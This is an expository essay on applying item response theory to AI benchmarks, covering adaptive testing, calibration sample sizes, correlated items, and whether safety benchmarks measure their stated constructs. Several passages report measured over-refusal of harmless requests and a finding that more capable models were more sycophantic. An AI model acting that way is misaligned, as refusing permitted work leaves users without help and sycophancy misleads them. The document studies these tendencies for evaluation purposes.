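De Jong could listen again to a suspicious recording, but people who evaluate AI systems seldom have time for a similar check because their tests are so large. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, has 14,042 questions, and a developer who wants to watch a model improve during training may have to run it on dozens of saved copies of the model. Every answer takes computing time, yet the developer could have predicted most of them, and predictable answers give almost no information. So evaluators have started to choose a few questions by their statistics and drop the rest.

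Much of the current interest in short benchmarks comes from *tinyBenchmarks*, in which Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) fitted IRT models to existing language models' answers and used them to cut well-known benchmarks to 100 items each. Kipnis and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *metabench*, with an average of 143 items per benchmark. In 2026, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examined 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Between 1% and 3% of the questions were enough to predict how a model would do on the whole suite.

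If so few questions can stand in for the rest, most of a benchmark is redundant for ranking models. The remaining questions may still not measure the ability the benchmark is named for, and choosing them for how informative they are could make them better or worse measures of it.

### How an adaptive test picks its questions

The short tests above are fixed, so every model gets the same items. An adaptive test picks each question based on the answers so far, much as an oral examiner moves on to harder questions when a candidate does well. Educational testers have used computerized versions for decades.

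The first step is calibration. The evaluator collects many earlier models' answers to every item and fits an IRT model, usually the two-parameter one, to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. She then treats these estimates as known values.

Next she needs a starting estimate of the new model's trait θ. Before the first question she has only a prior, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so she starts at 0. The computer calculates the information a²P(1 − P) for every item at that value and gives the model the item with the highest result. After the model answers, the computer updates the estimate to the most probable value of θ, selects the remaining item with the most information at that value, and repeats. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this loop to safety benchmarks and points out that the rule favours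 items with high discrimination and a difficulty that matches the current estimate.

Suppose the pool has plenty of items with a discrimination of 1.5 at every difficulty. The first item has difficulty 0. If the model answers it correctly, the ability estimate rises to 0.49 and its standard error falls from 1 to 0.82, so the second item has a difficulty of about 0.5. If the model gets that item wrong, the estimate drops to 0.13, with a standard error of 0.69, and the third item has a difficulty close to that estimate. The changes in the estimate get smaller as answers accumulate.

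The test stops after a fixed number of items, or when the standard error is small enough. An item with a discrimination of 1.5 adds at most 1.5²/4 = 0.56 to the information. A standard error of 0.2 requires a total of 25, and the prior supplies 1 of that, so the test needs at least 43 such items, even if each item's difficulty exactly matches the model's ability.

The percentage of correct answers is nearly useless for comparing models on a well-matched adaptive test. Each model gets questions it has about an even chance of answering correctly, so weak and strong models both score near 50%. Only the estimates of θ are comparable, and only if measurement invariance holds between the new model and the earlier ones. An adaptive test relies on this assumption more heavily than a fixed test, because two models may share no questions.

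The selection rule also squares each item's discrimination, so it would have chosen de Jong's politics item early, even though that item's discrimination looked high for the wrong reason.

### Following models through training

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive testing on six language models whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They used between 61 and 94 checkpoints per model and six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, which tests commonsense about how everyday situations continue. They estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 other models on a public leaderboard. They left the six test models and their close relatives out of this calibration, so the adaptive tests were run on new models.

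They compared three ways of using the same number of items: a random selection scored by percentage correct, a random selection scored by IRT, and their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking. One measure was how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another meant to measure the same capability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Another was how much a model's training curve jumps about. They added up the sizes of the jumps between neighbouring checkpoints and divided by the change from the first checkpoint to the last, so a steadily rising curve scores about 1. Lower is better on both measures.

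| Items | Rank distance: random, percentage correct | Rank distance: random, IRT | Rank distance: adaptive | Jumpiness: random, percentage correct | Jumpiness: random, IRT | Jumpiness: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

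Fifty adaptive items predicted the rank on the other benchmark slightly better than 500 random items did. Much of this improvement comes from IRT scoring, and with 500 items, choosing them adaptively adds almost nothing more. But adaptive choice with 500 items cuts the jumps in the curve by more than half, while IRT scoring alone doesn't reduce them at all. The theory predicts this, since more information means a smaller standard error, and a curve with smaller errors jumps less.

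The work of Hofmann and colleagues also helps to settle an earlier disagreement about IRT. Madaan and colleagues (2024) wrote of its "false promise" for language models because the short tests built with it gave noisier results. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed the noise. The 100-item tests from *tinyBenchmarks* had a rank distance of 9.8, nearly as good as the 8.7 for their own tests, but a jumpiness of 30.5, worse than random items. They blame the fixed selection, because one set of items cannot suit a model both at the start and at the end of its training.

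The other results are mostly encouraging too. When the adaptive test stopped at a chosen precision, it needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in one model's training and more than 80 midway, so any fixed length would have been too long at some checkpoints or too short at others. Late in the training of another model, OLMo2-7B, the percentage correct on HellaSwag levelled off while the estimated trait kept rising. Among 100 MMLU questions, the adaptive test included on average 0.01 with a wrong answer key, compared with 0.75 in a random selection. Strong models tend to be marked wrong on such questions, which lowers the questions' discrimination and keeps them out of the test. The test would not screen out questions whose faults raise their discrimination.

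The method works less well at the top of the scale. If none of the calibration models solved an item, the fit can show only that it is very hard, and all such items get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones will soon reach these items, and the test then has no basis for choosing among them. This is a serious limitation for testing the newest frontier models, which usually beat all their predecessors. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly.

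### What twelve models reveal about 41,871 items

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used IRT to judge the benchmarks themselves. They tested 12 models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items in total. Eight of the models were strong for the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four were chosen for being weak, such as Vicuna-7B.

Their IRT model has four parameters per item:

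P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, a is discrimination and b is difficulty. The guessing rate, c, is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. Zhou and colleagues call d *feasibility*, because even a perfect test-taker will miss some questions that are ambiguous or wrongly keyed. They estimate these parameters and θ with PSN-IRT, a pair of small neural networks. One network maps each model's identity to a value of θ, and the other maps each item's identity to its four parameters. Training adjusts both networks until the formula predicts the observed right and wrong answers as well as possible.

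PSN-IRT predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for four conventional ways of fitting the same formula. Zhou and colleagues also report that it ranks the models more reliably. When they split the test items in two and ranked the models on each half, PSN-IRT gave identical rankings, for a Kendall's τ of 1. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Three of the four conventional methods got 0.97. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.97 means the two rankings disagreed on a single pair.

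These are the average item properties for five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Discrimination | Guessing | Feasibility | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.0008 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.0014 |
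| TheoremQA (university theorems) | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0013 |

GPQA Diamond has the lowest average discrimination of the eleven benchmarks but the highest average information. MATH and GSM8K have the highest discriminations but the lowest information. As in the earlier comparison, the flat, hard items are more informative than the steep, easy ones. Item difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had trait values above 3.0, so most items were too easy to separate the strong models. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the same items would presumably separate today's best models even less.

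Two further findings need more caution. Many items had surprisingly high guessing rates, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a warning sign of contamination. For example, a four-option question about the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's studies of memory had an estimated guessing rate of 0.75, where blind guessing would give 0.25. The question is available online, so models may have memorised it. But the estimate would be just as high if weak models knew the answer, and it depends heavily on four weak models. The finding on feasibility has the same weakness at the other end of the scale. Zhou and colleagues suspect that badly designed questions explain the low values for TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond. However, if none of the twelve models is good enough to solve an item reliably, the data can't show whether a better model would. Finding out would require reading the questions or waiting for better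 models.

They then built short tests, by taking the items with the most information, and compared the resulting rankings with a ranking by human preference. This ranking came from two public websites, Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. The coefficients that Zhou and colleagues report fit a comparison of ten models, seven of them strong, and they are easier to judge as numbers of pairs:

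| Items | Pairs of strong models ordered as people order them | All pairs ordered as people order them |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 13 of 21 | 37 of 45 |
| 1,000 random items | 13 of 21 | 37 of 45 |
| 400 most informative items | 18 of 21 | 38 of 45 |
| 1,000 most informative items | 20 of 21 | 38 of 45 |

Among strong models this is a big improvement. A random ordering of seven models would get 20 or more pairs right only once in 720 times. Choosing the most discriminating items worked much worse, because those items mainly separate strong models from weak ones, and the strong models all got practically the same score on them.

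The last column is less impressive, since the 1,000 most informative items get only one more pair right than the full benchmark. The full benchmark gets eight pairs wrong, all among the strong models. The 1,000 items get one pair wrong among the strong models but seven overall. If the same items produced both figures, six of the wrong pairs involve a weak model, and at least three of these place a weak model above a strong one. Items that are informative about strong models may be nearly useless for weak ones, but it is still strange for a benchmark to rank a weak model above a strong one, and somebody should check which questions caused it.

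### What a short test should agree with

Most work on short benchmarks counts a short test as successful if it reproduces the full test's scores or ranking. This is the right standard for someone who already trusts the full benchmark and wants to save money, but meeting it is not evidence that the full benchmark measures its construct. A short version of the coding benchmark whose questions were copied from a tutorial website would also reproduce the full ranking, and it would still measure exposure to the website.

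Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of items from performance over a wider population of items. Running every item in a benchmark eliminates a short test's error in estimating performance on that fixed set, but an estimate for the wider population still has error from which items the designers happened to write. Neither kind of performance is a construct such as reasoning. Inferring reasoning ability from performance over a population of items requires an account of how reasoning produces answers. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) argues that evaluators should start from such a theory of capability and derive their estimation methods from it.

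A short test's agreement with the full benchmark can even conflict with its agreement with an outside measure. If the full benchmark orders 13 of 21 pairs the way people do, and a short test orders 20 of the 21 that way, the two tests must disagree on at least seven pairs. The short test would then look like a poor abbreviation by the usual standard, which is agreement with the full benchmark.

In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, a later analysis of the same data, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fitted PSN-IRT to 29,309 of the items and measured how well a short test recovers the ranking from all of them. When he scored by percentage correct, the 1,000 items with the highest information reached a Kendall's τ of 0.69, while random sets of 1,000 averaged 0.89. With IRT scoring, the figures were 0.66 and almost 1.00. Averaging each item's information over the uncertainty in its difficulty raised the selected items'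 τ to 0.87 with percentage scoring and 0.91 with IRT scoring, but this still didn't reliably beat random selection. He attributes the result to using the full set's ranking as the standard, since a large random sample will almost always resemble the set it came from. He could not repeat the comparison with human preference because the public arenas had retired several of the older models.

Among these studies, Zhou and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues check their short tests against something outside the benchmark. Both checks are useful but limited. Costa describes Chatbot Arena as measuring perceived comparative usefulness, under a mix of user requests that changes over time. People may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, so even an excellent mathematics benchmark could give different results from the arena.

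Hofmann and colleagues check for convergent validity but call their measure "validity" without qualification, which seems too strong. MMLU and ARC Challenge are both multiple-choice tests of knowledge, so a model could do well on both because it handles the format well. A check of discriminant validity would test whether MMLU predicts ARC Challenge better than it predicts a benchmark for a quite different capability. Without that check, the smaller rank distances show only that the adaptive test more precisely measures something the two benchmarks share.

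### Why information does not simply add up

All of these methods add up the information from separate items, which is correct only under local independence. Benchmarks violate this assumption in ordinary ways. For example, a model that is unusually good at geometry for its general level in mathematics will do better than expected on many geometry questions, so after the first few, the rest provide less new information.

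The cost can be calculated. Each item contributes a(x − P) to the slope of the log-likelihood, and the variance of this contribution is the item's information I. Suppose that n items have the same information and that the deviations x − P have an average correlation of r between items after the trait has been taken into account. The variance of the sum is then

nI + n(n − 1)rI = nI(1 + (n − 1)r)

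The variance of the estimated trait is approximately this quantity divided by (nI)², which comes to (1 + (n − 1)r) / (nI). With r = 0 it is the familiar 1/(nI). Otherwise the n items are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/r. If r is 0.01, no number of items will ever be worth more than 100.

An exploratory analysis from 2026 applied this formula to Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems, with the answers of about 70 models to roughly 1,000 items. It is informal work, a quick project whose author calls the write-up messy and some of the assumptions plainly false, including the assumption that all items carry equal information. The author estimated r in four ways. The last column below applies the formula to the rounded values of r:

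| How the author estimated r | r | Ceiling | What 1,000 items are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, with a mistaken correction | 0.0391 | about 26 | about 25 |
| Corrected average | 0.0019 | about 518 | about 345 |
| Average weighted by information | 0.0013 | about 746 | about 435 |
| From the way information grew with the number of items | 0.0008 | about 1,263 | about 556 |

The first row should not count for much, because the author used the number of models in a correction that called for the number of items. The ceilings in the other three rows still differ by more than a factor of two. The author prefers the last estimate, which uses the whole dataset. If that estimate is right, the usual formula understates the standard error for 1,000 items by about a quarter.

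A correlation of 0.0008 is far too weak to notice between any two questions. It matters only because 1,000 questions form almost half a million pairs. A small test has far fewer pairs, so the correlation is hard to estimate from one. With 200 questions the estimate was 0.0015, give or take 0.0010, and with 50 questions the uncertainty was as large as the estimate.

These numbers partly support short benchmarks. With r = 0.0008, 100 items are worth about 93 independent ones and 1,000 items about 556, so ten times as many items give only six times the information. But that value of r is an average over the whole benchmark, and the items in a short test aren't a typical sample of it. Items that depend on the same secondary skill, or that are near copies of each other, can all look steep because their results are correlated. A rule that selects steep items may therefore pick many of these, which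 would make r higher in the short test than in the full benchmark.

### How many models a calibration needs

Psychologists usually calibrate a test on many more people than it has questions, whereas AI benchmarks have many more questions than models to calibrate them on. This difference matters most to anyone who selects questions by their estimated properties.

If twelve models answered 41,871 questions by tossing coins, each question would have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. For any given ranking of the models, 11 of these patterns separate them perfectly, meaning that every model above some point in the ranking is right and every model below it is wrong. About 112 questions would therefore appear to discriminate perfectly by luck. With 102 models, the expected number is practically zero. So an evaluator who uses results from a few models to pick the most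 discriminating questions from a huge pool will pick many that only looked discriminating by chance.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem with simulations, where the true traits and item parameters are known. They took realistic values from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers under three IRT models and 18,000 conditions in all. They then tried to recover the true values with two classical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, and two that scale better to large datasets, variational inference and a neural estimator of the PSN-IRT type.

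The classical methods could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones still ran, but they could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. That describes the data of Zhou and colleagues fairly well, since they used twelve models, four of them deliberately weak. They tested the stability of their estimates by refitting on random subsets of the items, and the new parameters had correlations between 0.74 and 0.95 with the original ones. But every refit used the same models, so the test doesn't address the more worrying possibility that the parameters would change with a different set of models.

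Error bars for such a fit are also hard to calculate. Mandujano Reyes calculated them for the twelve models and concluded that only 2 of the 66 pairs clearly differed in ability. This can hardly be right, because 32 of the pairs match a weak model with a strong one, and with 29,309 answers per model the standard error of a percentage correct is at most 0.3 points. His approximation probably greatly overstates the uncertainty, though a ranking without error bars would understate it.

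*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of 200 test-takers for a stable two-parameter fit. Hofmann and colleagues had 102 models and the safety study had 192. Even these counts may overstate how much information the calibration had, because models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so ten related models provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The instruction-following study had 15 models, and its two-parameter fit never converged. The estimated traits ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, on a scale where most values should lie within a few units of zero.

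A one-parameter fit did converge with the same 15 models. It has half as many item parameters to estimate, but it still needs some variation in the data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) checks for this by averaging 4p(1 − p), where p is a success rate, over the models and then separately over the items. It sets a minimum of 0.3 for each average. If all the rates were equal, they would have to be between about 8% and 92% to meet that minimum. The paper also checks how often the answers contradict the order of difficulty that a one-parameter model implies.

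An evaluator with few models could therefore skip estimating discriminations and match items to models by difficulty alone. The adaptive test would then need more questions to reach the same nominal precision, because it could no longer select items for high discrimination. But it would also stop favouring items whose estimated discriminations are high by chance or because the items measure something else.

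## A bias benchmark that ranks models by reasoning

Hofmann and colleagues checked that benchmarks for the same capability agree, but they did not check that benchmarks for different capabilities disagree. The second check requires results from many models on many benchmarks, which few researchers have. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected such results for 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks are meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning, and 39 are meant to measure aspects of safety, such as refusing harmful requests.

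They found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranks models more like the reasoning tests do than like the other bias tests do. BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one Anthropic reported when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

### Crossing traits with methods

The method goes back to the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* in 1959. Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait, or because they work the same way. To tell these two causes apart, Campbell and Fiske measured several traits with each of several methods.

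Suppose a psychologist measures anxiety and sociability, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by friends. The two anxiety measures should correlate strongly despite their different methods, and more strongly than either does with a measure of sociability. The most revealing comparison is with the correlation between the two questionnaires, which share a method but not a trait. If that correlation is higher than the one between the two anxiety measures, the scores depend more on how people fill in questionnaires than on how anxious they are.

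AI benchmarks don't form such a grid, because nobody has built a multiple-choice version and a free-answer version of every safety concept. Their designers also describe what they want to measure in loose and varying terms. Desai and colleagues therefore gave each benchmark one of eleven labels, such as "reasoning", "refusal" or "bias". For example, they put a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". They then calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranks the models, using the Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks), and compared pairs that share a label with pairs that don't. Comparing groups meant they didn't have to pick one benchmark as the standard, which would be risky when hardly anyone has validated any of them.

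A ranking reduces each model's answers on a benchmark to a single position, so Desai and colleagues added a test that uses the individual responses. It compares two hypotheses about a pair of benchmarks, A and B. The simpler one is a Rasch model in which one trait per AI model accounts for its responses on both benchmarks. The alternative gives each AI model two traits, θ_A for the items in A and θ_B for the items in B. Desai and colleagues hid a random 20% of the responses, fitted both versions to the rest, and compared how well they predicted the hidden ones. They used hidden responses because the two-trait version has more parameters and could fit the visible ones better even if there were only one trait.

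They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The gain in AUC from using two traits instead of one is near zero if one trait is enough. It tends to be small even when the traits differ, because the one-trait and two-trait versions both estimate how hard each item is, and item difficulty alone predicts many responses. The gains are therefore more useful for comparing pairs of benchmarks than as absolute numbers.

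### Two reasons for the same wrong answer

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice items, generated from 325 templates, about nine kinds of bias, including age, religion and disability. Each item mentions two people and asks which of them fits a description. In the ambiguous items, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown" or an equivalent. The disambiguated items add a passage that gives the answer.

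Desai and colleagues give the example of a text which says that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The question is who is strong, and the options are "not answerable", John and Maria. A model that associates strength with men may answer John. A model without this association may also answer John if it fails to notice that the text doesn't say who is strong, and picks a name because the question seems to require one. Both models would get the same accuracy score.

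Suppose that when a careless model answers wrongly, it picks either name with equal probability, while a biased model picks John nine times out of ten. Given a wrong answer, "John" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of bias, and "Maria" has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5 in favour of carelessness. The mark "wrong" favours neither hypothesis because, as with the pupil who wrote 747, the scoring rule discards the part of the response that distinguishes them.

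Parrish and colleagues anticipated this, which is why BBQ has a second score. Each text comes with two opposite questions, such as who is bad at maths and who is good at it. They count how many of the answers that name a person follow the stereotype, and calculate

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

For ambiguous items, Parrish and colleagues multiply the result by the error rate. Two models could each get 60 of 100 ambiguous items right. If the first splits its 40 errors evenly, its bias score is 0. If 36 of the second model's errors follow the stereotype, its score is 0.4 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.32. Similarly, UnifiedQA, one of the models they tested, was equally accurate on ambiguous items about religion and nationality, but its errors followed stereotypes much more often for religion.

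To find out what BBQ accuracy measures, Desai and colleagues calculated a *relabelling statistic*, which is the benchmark's average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, minus its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. It came to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. When they split the models by release date, the statistic was positive in both halves, at 0.12 for models from before October 2024 and 0.18 for later ones. They had reason in advance to look for this result, because they knew that an earlier factor analysis had grouped BBQ accuracy with reasoning tasks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) had found three groups of tasks, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A later analysis described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found two factors, so the grouping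 was not firmly established.

Their accuracy score doesn't show which half of BBQ produces this, because it averages the ambiguous and disambiguated items. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had looked at the halves separately and found a correlation with general capability of 0.77 for the disambiguated half and −0.37 for the ambiguous half. This suggests that BBQ accuracy correlates with reasoning because half of the benchmark is a reading comprehension test. Parrish and colleagues included the disambiguated items mainly to see whether bias would override an answer given in the text.

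There is some evidence against this explanation. Desai and colleagues had to drop the disambiguated accuracy scores for gender and race because the best model barely outscored the median one. If the other categories are similar, the disambiguated items do little to separate the better models, and most of the differences in their ranking must come from the ambiguous items. Calculating the relabelling statistic separately for each half would settle the question.

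### A fairness test, and a control

The relabelling statistic for DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was 0.14 in favour of "knowledge", with an interval from 0.05 to 0.24. In this benchmark, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, given their race, gender, age, education and other attributes. The score depends on how much the rate of "yes" answers differs between groups. A model that knows how unequal American incomes are may predict larger differences and get a worse score, so the correlation with knowledge benchmarks is negative.

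The statistical evidence here is weaker than for BBQ. Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis because they saw the high correlations in the same data, so the interval overstates the certainty of the result. It is also debatable whether the benchmark is mislabeled. A well-informed model that predicts lower incomes for women is biased, because of its knowledge, if bias means treating groups differently, but it may not be biased if bias means holding false beliefs about groups. As with de Jong's politics item, knowledge is irrelevant to the construct under only one definition.

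For contrast, they applied the statistic to OR-Bench, a test of *over-refusal*, which is a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests that merely look harmful. When they compared OR-Bench with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, the statistic ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so OR-Bench clearly belongs with the other over-refusal benchmarks. But there are only two others, XSTest and SGXSTest, and all three use the same kind of prompt and the same language model as a judge, so they share a method as well as a concept. The comparison shows that the statistic can be strongly negative, but not that it responds to the concept rather than the method.

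### Labels that do not hold together

Desai and colleagues excluded eight benchmarks from the wider comparison, four because the top models scored too close together and four because of formatting problems. This left 48 for the analysis of rankings. The test of one trait against two requires items scored only as right or wrong, and 37 of the 48 had such items.

Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed much better than benchmarks with the same safety label. The average correlation was 0.29 higher. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite ways. The individual responses gave a similar picture:

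| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from two traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Capability benchmarks with the same label are related, but those with different labels are related about as closely. Two reasoning benchmarks have slightly less in common than a reasoning benchmark has with a knowledge benchmark. Model rankings also agreed as well between capability benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label, except for summarization. A developer who reports one reasoning score and one knowledge score may therefore be reporting much the same thing twice, perhaps because a single general factor drives both.

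Refusal and over-refusal can be told apart by their scores, which had an average correlation of −0.42. A high score is desirable on both, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. By contrast, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The average difference was only 0.04, ignoring the signs of the correlations, some of which were negative. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

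Desai and colleagues warn against treating low agreement as proof that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since the construct may have many parts. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. The label "unsafe behaviour" covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons, a tendency to repeat the user's opinions, and answers to questions about advanced AI risks. There's no reason to expect a sycophantic model to know more about pathogens, so the low agreement there reflects the range of things the label covers.

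This defence creates a problem for anyone who reports a single benchmark per concept. If bias consists of several unrelated tendencies, a good result on BBQ provides little information about the ones it doesn't test, even if BBQ measures its own part perfectly.

### How the scoring gets into the ranking

The third comparison that Campbell and Fiske recommended is between tests that share a method. Desai and colleagues came across effects of method before their main analysis, when they compared their results with HELM, a large evaluation project introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). The two projects shared 14 benchmarks and three models. Their rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks, but only 0.25 on the other four.

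On those four benchmarks, models write a free answer and a program checks whether it exactly matches the key. HELM puts a few solved examples in the prompt, which show the model the expected answer format, while Desai and colleagues gave only instructions. On one of the four, Llama 2 70B never produced an answer that the program could score. On another, bAbI, the instructions called for a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items was a route such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions got these wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. Such items rank models by whether they ignore a faulty instruction, so Desai and colleagues were right to drop these benchmarks.

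The agreement on the other ten is weaker support than it seems. With three models and no ties, the Spearman correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Desai and colleagues also dropped any free-answer benchmark that ordered the three models differently from HELM, so the four they kept were bound to agree with it. If the correlations for those four average nearly 1, those for the six multiple-choice benchmarks must average about 0.6. The models compared were also not all identical, since HELM had tested the basic versions of two Llama models and Desai and colleagues tested the chat versions.

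They then asked whether a shared label or a shared scoring format better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, and free answers judged by a language model. In a regression over pairs of benchmarks labelled as reasoning, comprehension or refusal, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

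This last result rests on very few benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence against the concept labels than it appears. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a judge, and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension benchmarks do. Most pairs therefore share both format and concept or neither, and the regression can't separate their effects. Only 35 of the 190 pairs share one without the other. Sixteen of these pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and those two capability labels don't separate anyway. The other 19 all involve a single multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench. The three-format comparison is better because it also distinguishes formats within the reasoning benchmarks.

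SG-Bench uses several kinds of test to measure the safety of language models. Model rankings on its multiple-choice test resemble those on other multiple-choice tests, with correlations of about 0.5 with the law school admission test and with a synthetic reasoning test. Choosing the safer of two written answers is apparently a different skill from refusing when a user asks for something dangerous.

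Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, which allows a comparison closer to Campbell and Fiske's original grid. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the scores from the same benchmark agreed better, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. A general tendency for models with one kind of bias to have the other wouldn't explain this, because scores from different benchmarks should then also agree, and they don't.

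Ren and colleagues found an even clearer example of a scoring effect, because the questions stay the same. They measured *calibration*, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, on the questions in MMLU. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answers. Across models, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A second measure, which only compares confidence with how often the model is right, had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score also depends on how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones. It is useful for comparing ways of calibrating one model, but it ranks different models almost exactly by accuracy.

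### Earlier and later studies of safety benchmarks

Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety benchmark scores rise simply because models become more capable. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on twelve capability benchmarks into one score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then correlated this score with the models' results on each safety benchmark.

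Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement in everyday situations, had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests. Two bias benchmarks had correlations of about 0.3 with capability, and scores for avoiding sycophancy had a correlation of −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, and they recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability.

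The low correlations that Ren and colleagues found for bias are compatible with the later results. A correlation of 0.3 with capability is low, but higher than a near-zero correlation with another bias benchmark. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

Because ETHICS scores correlate highly with capability, if a developer trains a larger model and its score rises, the rise isn't evidence of any special effort on safety. ETHICS may still measure moral knowledge, since more capable models presumably know more about what people consider wrong.

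*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* approached the question from within the safety benchmarks. It estimated a separate trait for each model on each of eight benchmarks, and then used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of factors behind the eight traits. This part of the study used the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. These are the three factors, along with how each benchmark scores its answers:

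| Benchmark | Meant to test | Scoring | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | BLEURT, a learned measure of text similarity | Truthfulness |
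| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching of phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Matching of phrases | Contextual harm |

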